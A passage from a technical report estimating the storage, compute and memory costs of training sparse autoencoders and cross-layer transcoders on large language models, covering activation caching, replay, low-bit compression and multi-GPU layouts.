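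$$n > \frac{g+w}{g-r} .$$

Here $n$ counts uses across all training runs. Six SAEs that each go through a cache eight times use every activation 48 times.

Draye and colleagues measured this trade-off for their CLT library. Reading activations from the cache was faster than computing them on the fly, but they had to write the cache once first. They plot how many reuses it takes to break even, with one curve for each level of parallel cache generation. Adding workers lowers that number in elapsed time, because the cache is ready sooner, but doesn't change it in GPU-hours, because ten workers that finish ten times sooner use ten times as many GPUs.

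For large models, caching activations saves time from the second use. At Goodfire's speed, a node takes 71 microseconds per token to run Kimi K2 Thinking, while a disk that reads 1 GB per second takes 14 to read the stored vector. If the vectors are written in the background, caching breaks even at 1.25 uses. The break-even is almost the same for Llama 3.1 8B on a single H100, where computing an activation takes 41 microseconds and reading it takes 8. For a very small model, caching may never save time. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, so an H100 at 40% of its peak speed could compute an activation in 0.6 microseconds, while the same disk would take 1.5 to read it.

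Llama 3.1 8B and Kimi K2 Thinking have the same break-even point, but recomputing activations past it costs much more on Kimi. The table uses the speeds estimated earlier for the two large models and 40% of an H100's peak speed for Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Kimi K2 Thinking | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours to run 1.28 billion tokens | 14 | 200 | 730 |
| GPU-hours to do so for 12 SAEs in turn | 170 | 2,400 | 8,800 |
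| One-layer activations per GPU-hour | 730 GB | 90 GB | 58 GB |

The last row shows how much data a researcher has to store to avoid repeating one GPU-hour of work. The figure is 730 GB for Llama 3.1 8B but only 90 GB for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Recomputing activations also occupies hardware throughout training. An 8-billion-parameter model fits on the same GPU as the SAE, but Kimi needs a whole node, which produces activations too slowly to keep one training GPU busy. At 40% of peak speed, an H100 could train an SAE with 131,072 latents on about 35,000 Kimi activations per second, 2.5 times what the node supplies. For an SAE with 16,384 latents, one GPU would need activations from 20 nodes running Kimi.

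Researchers can train several SAEs at once from the same forward passes, but they rarely know all the settings in advance. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B in *Cross-Layer TopK*, drawing random batches from a buffer of activations. They point out that with JumpReLU, a common activation function for dictionaries, researchers can't predict from the penalty setting how many latents will be active at the end of training, so reaching a chosen number takes repeated runs. A cache lets each of those runs use only the GPUs that train the dictionary, without running the trillion-parameter model again.

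### Replaying a smaller cache

With replay, an SAE trains on the same cached activations more than once. If the training budget is $N$ activations, counting repeats, and the cache holds $U$ different activations, training goes through the cache $N/U$ times. The disk space therefore depends only on $U$.

Replaying cached activations can't add anything the cache lacks. If a concept occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens and the tokens are independent, a cache of $U$ activations contains no example of it with probability $(1-p)^U$. For a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens, that probability is 14% with 20 million activations and practically zero with 320 million. Real tokens come from passages of related text, so a cache covers less than this formula implies. An SAE also needs more than one example to learn a direction, so the required cache size has to be determined by experiment.

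Koriagin and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on this in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. They trained SAEs on web text, using the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs had about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 128,000 latents, with an average of 32 active per token, and the training budgets were 128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion activations. For each combination of SAE size and budget, they tried eight cache sizes, from the full budget down to 1/128 of it, for a total of 96 runs. Every SAE within a combination received the same number of updates, so only the variety of the data changed.

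They measured quality by explained variance, the share of the variation in a million held-out activations that the SAE's reconstructions capture. Small caches clearly hurt. With 16,000 latents and the smallest budget, going from 1 million different activations to 128 million raised explained variance from 0.580 to 0.639. After a certain size, the curve flattened. Koriagin and colleagues took the smallest cache within 0.005 of the best result as the start of the plateau, and they give a range up to the next size tested because the sizes in between are unknown. These are the results for the largest budget:

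| Latents | Best explained variance | Activations needed | Storage saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.653 | 20–40 million | 32–64 times |
| 32,000 | 0.681 | 40–80 million | 16–32 times |
| 64,000 | 0.703 | 80–160 million | 8–16 times |
| 128,000 | 0.720 | 160–320 million | 4–8 times |

The saving ranges from 4 to 64 times across all three budgets. The paper's headline figure of 8 to 64 times is based on only the smallest cache size in each range.

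The required cache doubles when the number of latents doubles, so each row corresponds to roughly 1,200 to 2,400 different activations per latent. This ratio is more useful for planning than the storage savings, which depend on how long the researcher would have trained anyway. The 16,000-latent SAE needed the same cache for training on 640 million activations as for 1.28 billion, so the longer run replayed the cache twice as many times.

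Results at the smallest budget understate how many activations large SAEs need. At that budget, the 128,000-latent SAE levelled off at 16–32 million activations, a tenth of what it needed at the 1.28 billion budget. But it levelled off at 0.673 instead of 0.720, because it had not trained long enough to benefit from more varied data.

To describe how repeats lose value, Koriagin and colleagues adapted a formula from research on training language models with limited text. If $R = N/U - 1$ is the number of repeats after the first pass, the cache is worth as much as

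$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

fresh activations. When $R$ is much smaller than $R^*$, a repeat is nearly as good as new data. When $R$ is much larger, further repeats add almost nothing, and the total can't exceed $U(1+R^*)$. The fitted value is $R^* = 103.3\,D^{-0.526}$, with $D$ the number of latents in thousands. This gives about 24 for 16,000 latents and 8 for 128,000, so large SAEs get less out of replay.

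As an example, take 128,000 latents and a cache of 160 million activations, replayed to reach 1.28 billion. There are seven repeats, and the formula values them at 4.7 fresh passes, for a total of about 910 million. The loss of 370 million sounds serious, but the fitted penalty for limited data falls slowly at this point:

$$\text{EV} = 0.760 - 0.328\,D^{-0.486} - 0.440\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-0.477},$$

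with $N_{\text{eff}}$ in millions. Fresh activations throughout would raise explained variance by less than 0.003.

The formula is better for a first estimate than for a final decision, because its typical error of 0.0048 is about as large as the 0.005 tolerance that defines the plateau. Its range of cache sizes matched the measured range in six of the twelve combinations of width and budget. In the other six, its range was one step larger, which wastes disk space but doesn't harm the SAE. The formula also predicted the 128,000-latent results from the smaller SAEs fairly well at the largest budget, but less well at the smaller budgets.

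Koriagin and colleagues found the plateau in every setting they tested: at layers 5 and 25 of the same model, in three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and with three different activation functions. The required cache size depended on the text and the tolerance. At 32,000 latents and a budget of 640 million, 40 million activations were enough for web text and Python code, while mathematical text needed 80 million. Halving the tolerance to 0.0025 doubled the required cache for three of the four SAE sizes. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of one step in cache size could be noise.

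Explained variance may not be the right measure. Koriagin and colleagues also ran 24 of the SAEs through SAEBench, which tests how useful an SAE is in practice. One test measures feature absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a more general one. For example, a latent for words that begin with S may not activate on "snake" because a snake latent already covers that word. Absorption did not follow reconstruction quality, and in the SAEs with 32,000 and 64,000 latents it got worse as the cache grew, even though explained variance improved. Automated interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model can describe what a latent responds to, needed two to four times as many activations as explained variance to come close to their best values. The remaining gain was small, though, and no test score dropped sharply at the recommended sizes.

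An SAE can reach the plateau in explained variance without learning rare concepts, because a latent that fires once in a million tokens contributes almost nothing to explained variance. A researcher who wants latents for a rare concept, such as a model's reasoning about whether someone is testing it, should add text containing that concept to the cache rather than rely on the plateau.

### Storing each activation in fewer bits

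A 32-bit cache is the easiest to shrink if the model runs in bf16, because each value in the residual stream then has only 16 bits and storing it in bf16 loses nothing. Any further savings should be measured from 16 bits, so a 4-bit cache is four times smaller, not the eight times it would be if measured from 32 bits.

It is hard to test whether 4 bits are enough, because SAE training is unstable. In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung trained one SAE on the original cache and another on a compressed copy. A latent survived if its activations on held-out text correlated above 0.9 with those of some latent in the second SAE. On GPT-2 small, only 70.5% of the latents survived when Yeung changed one value in a million, each by the smallest step that 32-bit numbers allow. Rounding the whole cache from 32-bit to fp16 left 60.6%, so much of that loss probably came from unstable training rather than reduced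 precision.

This happens because small differences early in training grow. Yeung added a tiny amount of noise to a single batch. Adding it at the start of training reduced agreement to 64.7%, while adding it halfway through left 99.9% of the latents in place. Any early change slightly alters the course of training, so the final percentage includes that effect as well as any information lost to compression.

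Yeung therefore calibrated the test with two reference points. Retraining on the same data with the same random seed gave the ceiling of 100%. Training on the uncompressed data with a different seed gives the floor, since researchers accept that much variation whenever they train an SAE. By this standard, a compressed cache is acceptable if it changes fewer latents than a new seed would. The results below are for layer 6 of GPT-2 small and layers 8 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B, an open model from EleutherAI, and count only latents that fire on more than 0.1% of tokens.

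| Latents that survive | GPT-2 small | Pythia, layer 8 | Pythia, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical data and seed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8-bit, standardized | 53.8% | 43.0% | 38.4% |
| 8-bit, plain | 46.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% |
| 4-bit, standardized | 37.7% | 25.8% | 26.1% |
| New seed (floor) | 23.0% | 15.7% | 18.4% |
| 4-bit, plain | 15.6% | 2.8% | 0.8% |

Plain 4-bit storage falls below the floor at every site because of how it chooses its scale. It keeps one scale $s$ per token, set by the largest value in the vector, and stores

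$$q_j = \text{round}\left(\frac{x_j}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max_j |x_j|}{7} .$$

Each $q_j$ is a whole number from −7 to 7. In many language models, a few channels (coordinates of the vector) have far larger values than the rest. If one channel holds 70 and the others lie between −3 and 3, then $s$ is 10 and all the others round to zero.

Standardizing fixes this by putting all the channels on the same scale before rounding. The software measures each channel's mean and standard deviation on a sample of the cache, then subtracts the first and divides by the second. Decoding reverses these steps. The whole cache needs only one mean and one standard deviation per channel, so the file size hardly changes. On GPT-2, standardizing reduced the rounding error from 46% of the vector's length to 10%. The standardized rows in the table also include a random rotation of the vectors, which researchers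 can leave out because it gave no benefit in a separate comparison on GPT-2.

Plain 4-bit storage loses many latents that SAEs otherwise find with every random seed. On GPT-2, 774 latents appeared with all three seeds. Standardized 4-bit storage (with rotation) kept 89% of them, while plain 4-bit storage kept 59%. At layer 16 of Pythia, the corresponding figures were 83% and 5%. The plain format did worse on the larger model and at the deeper layer, so standardizing probably matters more on models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

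With ten times the training budget, the floor on GPT-2 rose from 23.0% to 42.3% because agreement between seeds increased. Standardized 4-bit storage remained above the floor, but by a factor of only 1.09 instead of 1.63. On a fixed set of 774 stable latents, standardized storage improved from 89% to 94%. Plain 4-bit storage did not improve, so more training can't make up for what it loses.

Almost none of this shows up in reconstruction error. The unexplained variance was 13.55% for fp16 and 13.59% for standardized 4-bit with rotation, although the survival rates differed by 23 percentage points. The replay results rest mainly on explained variance, so they could miss a similar effect. Yeung also compared replay with fresh text using survival. SAEs trained on five passes over 20 million activations agreed with SAEs trained on 98 million fresh ones 32.8% of the time. Two SAEs trained on the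 fresh text with different seeds agreed 33.4% of the time, so replay changed very little. The cache held about 1,600 activations per latent, within the range where explained variance levelled off on Llama 3.1 8B.

A smaller format also lets a researcher fit more text on the same disk, but the extra text brought no benefit in Yeung's test. A 31 GB cache could hold 20 million activations in fp16 or 79 million in standardized 4-bit, and the resulting SAEs matched the fresh-text reference equally well. Once the cache is large enough for the dictionary, compression is better used to reduce disk space.

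Shortening the vectors instead of rounding them worked badly. Reducing GPT-2's 768 channels to 256 principal components preserved 7.8% of the latents, and a random projection to 256 numbers preserved 2.8%. Both methods took more space than 4-bit storage.

Compression sped up training only slightly on an A100 with a local disk, where the best 4-bit setup was 1.09 times as fast as the best 32-bit one. The 4-bit cache reached 129,000 tokens per second when decoded on the GPU but only 93,000 when decoded on the CPU, which was slower than the 32-bit cache's 117,000. Decoding should therefore run on the GPU, especially for small SAEs that go through data quickly.

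Draye and colleagues' library for CLTs has a built-in option to compress activations. It rounds them to 8 bits with a scale factor for each layer, then applies zstd, a general-purpose lossless compressor. This cut their 20 TB cache for Llama-3.2-1B to about 4 TB. They also report that 8-bit storage reduces the size by up to 3.6 times, which would leave 5.6 TB, so it is safer to plan with the 3.6 ratio. The library also supports LZ4, which compresses faster, but zstd's smaller files are better suited to a cache that is written once and read many times.

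Draye and colleagues report a 12.5% reconstruction error for this format, which is surprisingly high for 8 bits. Yeung's plain 8-bit format, with a scale for every token, had an error of 2.7% on GPT-2. If both measured error the same way, Draye and colleagues' 8-bit cache is less accurate than Yeung's standardized 4-bit one. The shared scale is the likely cause, because a single extreme value can make the rounding coarser for many tokens. Their CLT still explained about 75% of the variance in the MLP outputs, but they don't compare its latents with those of a CLT trained on uncompressed activations. Standardizing each channel first would be a sensible change to try.

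The evidence for 4-bit storage is also limited in other ways. Yeung tested two small models, and only SAEs with a fixed number of active latents ranked the formats clearly. With JumpReLU SAEs, fp16 and the standardized formats all scored within a few points of the floor, too close together to rank. Yeung also didn't test FP8 or formats with one scale per small block of values, which are both common on current GPUs.

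A researcher can repeat the calibration on a new model with four training runs and two evaluation passes. Caching 20 million activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, the same number as in the GPT-2 test, would take about 3 GPU-hours at Goodfire's speed, and the vectors would take up 290 GB in bf16.

### Sizing a cache for Kimi K2 Thinking

Suppose a researcher wants an SAE with 131,072 latents at one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking. The upper end of the range for that size is 320 million activations. They take 4.6 TB in 16-bit precision and just under 1.2 TB at 4 bits, compared with 43 TB for Goodfire's 3 billion tokens. The same arithmetic gives these sizes for other dictionaries:

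| Latents | Activations | Kimi, 16-bit | Kimi, 4-bit | Llama 405B, 16-bit | Llama 405B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 40 million | 0.6 TB | 0.14 TB | 1.3 TB | 0.3 TB |
| 131,072 | 320 million | 4.6 TB | 1.2 TB | 10.5 TB | 2.6 TB |
| 1,048,576 | 2.6 billion | 37 TB | 9.2 TB | 84 TB | 21 TB |

All of these figures extrapolate from much smaller models. The replay results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the 4-bit results from models with at most 1.4 billion. The last row also assumes that the number of activations per latent stays the same for an SAE eight times larger than any Koriagin and colleagues trained. If larger models represent more concepts, as Goodfire expects, the requirement would be higher. The figure in the last row is already close to the 3 billion tokens Goodfire collected, so replay may save very little disk space for a dictionary with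 a million latents.

A researcher can check the cache size before committing to it by collecting 320 million activations and training three SAEs with the same total training budget. The first uses 80 million of the activations, the second 160 million and the third all 320 million. If explained variance still rises by more than 0.005 from the second SAE to the third, the cache is probably too small. With a budget of 1.28 billion activations, each SAE would take about 10 H100-hours to train, and the training doesn't use the language model.

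Replay should come before compression, because it saves GPU time as well as disk. Collecting 320 million activations from Kimi K2 Thinking takes about 51 GPU-hours at Goodfire's speed, while collecting 1.28 billion fresh ones takes about 200. Including the SAE's own training, the first SAE takes about 61 GPU-hours with a cache and 213 without. Twelve SAEs trained one after another would take about 170 GPU-hours with a cache and 2,600 without. These estimates assume that neither disk nor network slows training, and Koriagin and colleagues did not time their runs to check this.

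At 4.6 TB, the cache fits on a server's own flash drives, so it may not need a separate shuffle. Compression is then optional, and with 16-bit storage the researcher doesn't have to justify rounding the activations further. Four-bit storage is more useful if the cache must be sent over a slow network or if the researcher wants to keep several layers. At four bits, one layer takes just under 1.2 TB, which would fit in the CPU memory of a server with 1.5 TB.

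CLTs are the main case where recomputing activations still makes sense on a large model. They need the input and output of every MLP, so storing 320 million tokens of Kimi K2 Thinking would take 560 TB at 16 bits and 140 TB at 4 bits. One GPU-hour regenerates about 11 TB of these activations, compared with 90 GB when only a single layer is needed. Training a CLT also takes far more compute per token than training an SAE, so running the language model is a smaller share of the total compute. Draye and colleagues report that EleutherAI's CLT library computes activations on the fly, but they prefer a cache for their own work on a 1-billion-parameter model.

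## Estimating the cost of training a dictionary

One activation cache can be reused for many dictionaries, but each dictionary needs its own training run. The compute for that run depends on the dictionary's parameter count and the number of training tokens. It ranges from under a day on one GPU for a small SAE to well over 100,000 GPU-hours for a CLT on Llama 3.1 405B.

### Parameters, compute and memory for an SAE

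For an SAE with $m$ latents, the size of the two matrices and the 6-FLOP rule give

$$P = 2dm, \qquad C = 6PT = 12\,dm\,T,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $C$ the compute and $T$ the number of training tokens. A transcoder for a single MLP has the same formula. $T$ counts an activation each time the SAE trains on it, so eight passes through a cache take as much compute as one pass through a cache eight times as large.

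Training in full 32-bit precision takes about 16 bytes of GPU memory per parameter: 4 for the weight, 4 for its gradient and 8 for the Adam optimizer's two running averages. The earlier figure of 12 bytes for mixed precision is based on a 16-bit weight and gradient. Weights stored in bf16, a 16-bit format, can lose small updates because bf16 rounds away any change below about 0.2% of a weight's value. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) stores its cached activations in bf16 but keeps the dictionary's parameters and the optimizer's averages in 32-bit.

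To convert compute to time, this report assumes that an H100 runs at half its peak of 989 trillion FLOPs per second, which gives $1.78 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs per hour. Half is higher than the 40% assumed for running Llama, but Anthropic uses it in its estimates, and Lieberum and colleagues reached 50.8% when they trained SAEs on TPUs.

| | Latents | Tokens | Parameters | Training state | H100-hours |
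|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 131,072 | 3 billion | 1.9 billion | 30 GB | 19 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 16.8 million | 40 billion | 241 billion | 3.8 TB | 32,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 131,072 | 3 billion | 4.3 billion | 69 GB | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16.8 million | 40 billion | 550 billion | 8.8 TB | 74,000 |

The smaller SAE uses as many tokens as Goodfire collected. The larger one is the same size as a GPT-4 SAE from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024).

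The smaller Kimi SAE trains in less than a day on one H100. The larger one has 128 times as many latents and trains on 13 times as many tokens, so it takes 1,700 times as much compute. Its weights, gradients and optimizer averages alone fill the memory of 49 H100s. Training it on 64 H100s would take three weeks. The larger SAE for Llama has more parameters than Llama itself.

The 16 bytes don't include the latents' values before the sparsity step, when every latent has a score for every token. With 16.8 million latents and a batch of 131,072 tokens, the size Gao and colleagues use in most experiments, these scores take 4.4 TB in 16-bit precision, more than the training state. Software can process the batch in pieces or spread the scores over many GPUs along with the latents. Gao and colleagues split their largest SAE 512 ways, which would leave under 9 GB of scores on each GPU.

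Some of the compute goes to latents that never activate. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, count a latent as dead if it doesn't activate on any of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the latents were dead in their 1-million-latent SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, and 65% were dead in the 34-million-latent one. Dense training uses as much compute on a dead latent as on a live one, so the largest SAE used almost three times as much compute per live latent as it did per latent overall.

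Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead latents in their largest SAE to 7% with two changes. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and they added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error that live latents leave. This term adds about 10% to the compute, which is worthwhile at this size.

### When training costs more than running the model

Collecting a fresh activation takes about 2 FLOPs per active parameter, while training on it takes $12dm$. The two are equal when

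$$m = \frac{N_{\text{active}}}{6d},$$

where $N_{\text{active}}$ is the number of active parameters. The crossover is about 0.74 million latents for Kimi K2 Thinking and 4.1 million for Llama 3.1 405B. Kimi's is lower because it has few active parameters for its width.

The formula compares FLOPs, but researchers pay for GPU time. If the language model runs at a fraction $u_{\text{LM}}$ of peak speed and SAE training at $u_{\text{SAE}}$, the crossover in GPU-hours is

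$$m = \frac{N_{\text{active}}}{6d} \times \frac{u_{\text{SAE}}}{u_{\text{LM}}}.$$

Goodfire's speed on Kimi K2 Thinking would be about 11% of an H100's peak. If SAE training runs at 50% of peak, the crossover rises from 0.74 to 3.3 million latents. For Llama 3.1 405B running at 40%, it rises only to 5.1 million. Accounting for the MoE model's low utilization therefore removes most of the difference between the two models.

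Replaying cached activations lowers the crossover, because it repeats the training but not the collection. With four passes through the cache, the crossover for Kimi falls from 3.3 million latents to about 0.8 million. Stopping the forward pass halfway through the model would halve that figure.

The crossover determines which part of a project to optimize first. Goodfire used 480 GPU-hours to collect activations, 25 times what it takes to train a 131,072-latent SAE, so a faster training loop would save almost nothing at that size. At 16.8 million latents, collecting 40 billion tokens at Goodfire's speed would take about 6,300 GPU-hours, a fifth of the training time, so the efficiency of the training code matters much more.

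### Sparse kernels

Only a hundred or so latents are active for any token, so most of the arithmetic in ordinary training multiplies by zero. Sparse kernels, which are GPU programs that each perform one operation, avoid this work by skipping the inactive latents.

The $12dm$ FLOPs per token come from six matrix products of $2dm$ each. The forward pass has two, one for the encoder and one for the decoder. The backward pass has four: the gradients for the encoder weights, the decoder weights, the latents and the input. (The last is needed only to train a bias that some SAEs subtract from the input.)

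The encoder's forward product has to stay dense, because all the latents must be scored to find the active ones. Gao and colleagues use sparse kernels, which process only the active latents, for the decoder and for the gradients of the weights and latents. For the input bias, they sum the gradients over the whole batch and then multiply by the encoder weights once. Only one of the six large products remains, so the compute falls by up to a factor of 6. The larger Kimi SAE would then need about 5,400 H100-hours instead of 32,000.

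That factor is a limit, because GPUs are much better at dense arithmetic than at looking up scattered rows of a matrix. Draye and colleagues timed dense and sparse versions of a CLT decoder on a model of width 2,048. With 16,384 latents, the sparse version was faster only when fewer than about 20 were active, and with 65,536 latents, only when fewer than about 100 were. At the break-even point, the sparse version did roughly 700 times less arithmetic in the same time. Sparse kernels are therefore most useful for very large dictionaries, where the active share is tiny.

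The activation function also affects how much computation a researcher can skip. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents, so the number of active latents is known in advance. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, using an approximate gradient that is nonzero for some inactive latents. Ameisen and colleagues think that ignoring this gradient for inactive latents might do no harm, but they haven't tried it.

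Sparse kernels save time and some working memory, but they don't shrink the 3.8 TB of training state. The optimizer keeps its averages for every latent, whether or not it was active in the last batch.

### Why a cross-layer transcoder costs so much more

Because a CLT latent writes to its own layer and every later one, a latent in the first layer has $L$ decoder vectors, while one in the last layer has only one. If every layer has the same number of latents, the average is $(L+1)/2$. For $M$ latents over all layers, a good approximation is

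$$P \approx Md\left(1+\frac{L}{2}\right), \qquad C \approx 6Md\left(1+\frac{L}{2}\right)T .$$

The 1 stands for the encoder and $L/2$ for the decoders. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents would have only $2Md$ parameters. If the number of latents per layer stays fixed, $M$ also grows with $L$, so the CLT's parameter count grows with $L^2$.

Ameisen and colleagues published compute estimates for CLTs on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, which provide a check:

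| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 42 |
| Width | 2,304 | 3,584 |
| Latents, all layers | 2 million | 5 million |
| Tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| FLOPs from the formula | $3.9 \times 10^{20}$ | $7.1 \times 10^{21}$ |
| FLOPs published by Anthropic | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ | $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ |
| H100-hours published by Anthropic | 210 | 3,844 |

The formula comes within 3% of both of Anthropic's figures. This confirms the parameter count and the 6-FLOP rule, but not that real hardware would reach half its peak speed, because Anthropic's figures are also estimates.

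The estimates for the two example models each assume 10 million latents in total, trained on 5 billion tokens. These figures continue the pattern of the Gemma estimates. The dictionary size is not excessive, at about 164,000 latents per layer for Kimi K2 Thinking and 79,000 for Llama 3.1 405B.

| 10 million latents, 5 billion tokens | Kimi K2 Thinking | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.3 trillion | 10.5 trillion |
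| Compute | $6.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs |
| H100-hours | 38,000 | 177,000 |
| Training state | 36 TB | 168 TB |
| H100s needed to hold it | about 450 | about 2,100 |

Training the Llama CLT takes less than 1% of the compute Meta used to train Llama. But a group can't run the job slowly on a few servers because it needs too much memory. The Kimi CLT needs hundreds of H100s at once unless the software keeps most of the training state outside the GPUs.

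Running the language model takes little compute by comparison. At Goodfire's speed, Kimi K2 Thinking would process the 5 billion tokens in about 800 GPU-hours. Training a CLT takes more FLOPs than collecting its activations above a total of only 47,000 latents across all layers for Kimi and 129,000 for Llama.

Published runs suggest that these estimates are too low. Draye and colleagues' CLT for a 1-billion-parameter model took 17 hours on eight H100s, about seven times what the formula gives for one pass through its 300 million tokens. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs with 32,768 latents in each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, on 3.2 billion tokens. The formula gives about 990 H100-hours for this run. They report that their fastest code takes 0.355 seconds per step on 128 GPUs with a batch of 8,192 tokens. If each step covers one such batch, the run would take 39 hours, or 4,900 GPU-hours.

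Slower GPUs could explain part of the second gap. Spreading a CLT over many GPUs probably also contributes, because it splits the work into many small multiplications that keep each GPU waiting for data. For a first budget on Kimi K2 Thinking, it's safer to treat 38,000 H100-hours as the lower end and allow for several times as much until a test run measures how fast the code runs.

### Splitting a dictionary over many GPUs

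A dictionary that fits on one GPU can be trained with data parallelism, but the GPUs must sum their gradients for all $2dm$ parameters after each batch.

The alternative is to split the dictionary by latent. Ameisen and colleagues describe the steps for each batch:

1. Every GPU receives the input activations and the targets.
2. It computes a partial reconstruction from its own latents.
3. An all-reduce adds the partial reconstructions into the full one.
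4. Each GPU compares this with the target and updates its own latents.

Splitting an SAE's latents across GPUs requires an all-reduce that sums $Bd$ numbers for a batch of $B$ tokens. Data parallelism sums $2dm$ numbers, which is $2m/B$ times as many. With $m$ = 131,072 latents, that is 64 times as many for a batch of 4,096 tokens, but only twice as many for a batch of 131,072, which helps explain why Gao and colleagues consider large batches very important for parallel training. They combine both methods. With TopK, GPUs that split the latents also have to compare their highest-scoring latents to find the overall top $k$.

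Splitting the dictionary across GPUs by latent is harder for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), because the reconstruction covers every layer. Ameisen and colleagues point out that per-layer transcoders and CLTs need the same FLOPs on each GPU, because memory limits how many parameters each GPU can hold. But CLTs need $L$ times as much network bandwidth.

Suppose each H100 uses 40 GB for training state, which is enough for 2.5 billion parameters. Each GPU then takes 0.12 seconds to do the arithmetic for a batch of 4,096 tokens, whatever the dictionary's total size. An all-reduce sends roughly twice as much data as it adds up, and a server with eight GPUs and a 400-gigabit link for each can send about 400 GB per second.

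| Per batch of 4,096 tokens | SAE on Kimi | CLT on Kimi | CLT on Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in the all-reduce | 59 MB | 3.6 GB | 17 GB |
| Time for the all-reduce | 0.0003 s | 0.02 s | 0.08 s |
| Time to deliver activations | 0.0001 s | 0.02 s | 0.08 s |
| Time for arithmetic | 0.12 s | 0.12 s | 0.12 s |

Network traffic hardly matters for the SAE. For the Kimi CLT, it takes about 30% as long as the arithmetic, and careful software can do both at the same time. For the Llama CLT, it takes longer than the arithmetic even at the network's full theoretical speed, so the GPUs would have to wait for data. A larger batch doesn't help, because it increases the arithmetic and the traffic by the same proportion.

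Ameisen and colleagues suggested a layout that avoids the all-reduce, but did not build it. The encoder stays split by latent, while the decoder is split by output coordinate. Each GPU reconstructs its own slice of the output vectors and computes the error for that slice. It needs all the active latents to do this, so the GPUs exchange those instead of partial reconstructions. In Zhuo and colleagues' CLT, a token has 360 active latents, while its full reconstruction has 147,456 numbers.

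Zhuo and colleagues built this layout and timed it with three decoders that give the same results:

| 128 GPUs, 8,192 tokens | Time per step | Compute | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder both split by latent | 1.025 s | 0.800 s | 0.224 s |
| New layout, dense decoder | 0.552 s | 0.451 s | 0.101 s |
| New layout, sparse lookup | 0.436 s | 0.334 s | 0.102 s |
| New layout, lookup and sum in one kernel | 0.355 s | 0.281 s | 0.074 s |

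The new layout alone nearly halved the time, and the best sparse kernel brought the total speedup to 2.9 times. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that sparse kernels and communication could reduce a CLT's FLOPs by up to $L/2$, which is about 30 for Kimi K2 Thinking and 63 for Llama 3.1 405B. For the 36-layer model, the same rule gives a limit of 18, about six times the measured speedup. Encoding is still dense, and looking up decoder vectors takes time despite involving little arithmetic.

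Google DeepMind took a similar route for *Gemma Scope 2*, its second public suite of dictionaries. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report that with sparse kernels, the effective FLOPs of their multi-layer dictionaries grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. The number of parameters still grows with the square, so they split the decoder weights over many chips and used as little data parallelism as possible. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, they released single-layer dictionaries and crosscoders that cover four layers.

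Those crosscoders are a useful compromise for larger models. Each latent reads from one of the four layers and reconstructs the activations at that layer and any later ones of the four. Counted the same way as for a CLT, a latent has 2.5 decoder vectors on average. A crosscoder with a million latents on Kimi K2 Thinking would have 25 billion parameters and 400 GB of training state, which fits on one eight-GPU server. Training it on 5 billion tokens would take about 420 H100-hours at half of peak speed. But it describes states in the residual stream, so it can't replace the MLPs in an attribution graph as a CLT does.

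### Starting from single-layer dictionaries

Single-layer dictionaries are easier to train than a CLT, which can start from them instead of from random weights. McDougall and colleagues first tried joining the latents from separate layers into one multi-layer dictionary. This produced many duplicates, because neighbouring layers often have latents for the same concept.

Their improved method goes through the layers from first to last. Each time it selects a latent, it searches the later layers for the latents whose encoder vectors best match the selected latent's decoder vector. It marks these as already covered and avoids them when it reaches their layer. The combined dictionary starts with far more active latents per token than the researchers want, so training gradually lowers the target number over the first 50,000 steps, about 200 million tokens at their batch size.

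McDougall and colleagues report that this shortens training, but they don't say by how much. As evidence, they show that a four-layer crosscoder's decoder vectors still pointed in fairly similar directions to their starting values at the end of training, which suggests that the single-layer latents were a good starting point. A CLT over 61 or 126 layers has to learn many more decoder vectors that no single-layer dictionary provides.

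The method can save training tokens, but the CLT has as many parameters as before and needs the same 36 TB or 168 TB. A researcher also has to train the single-layer dictionaries first, though these are useful on their own.

The same idea works between versions of a model. For the instruction-tuned Gemma models, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned the SAEs they had trained on the pretrained versions, using chat data. A researcher who has an SAE for one version of a large open model could do the same for its successor if the successor has the same width and was trained further from the same weights.

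### Cross-layer or per-layer transcoders

Per-layer transcoders can have more latents than a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with the same number of parameters, and a fair comparison has to account for this. A CLT has $(1+L/2)/2$ times as many parameters per latent, where $L$ is the number of layers in the model. This ratio is 5 for an 18-layer model, 16 for Kimi K2 Thinking and 32 for Llama 3.1 405B.

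Ameisen and colleagues found that with the same training compute, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about as well on others, even without sparse kernels. Each CLT latent takes more compute to train, but this was offset because CLTs needed far fewer latents to reach the same quality, since one latent can replace several near-copies in different layers.

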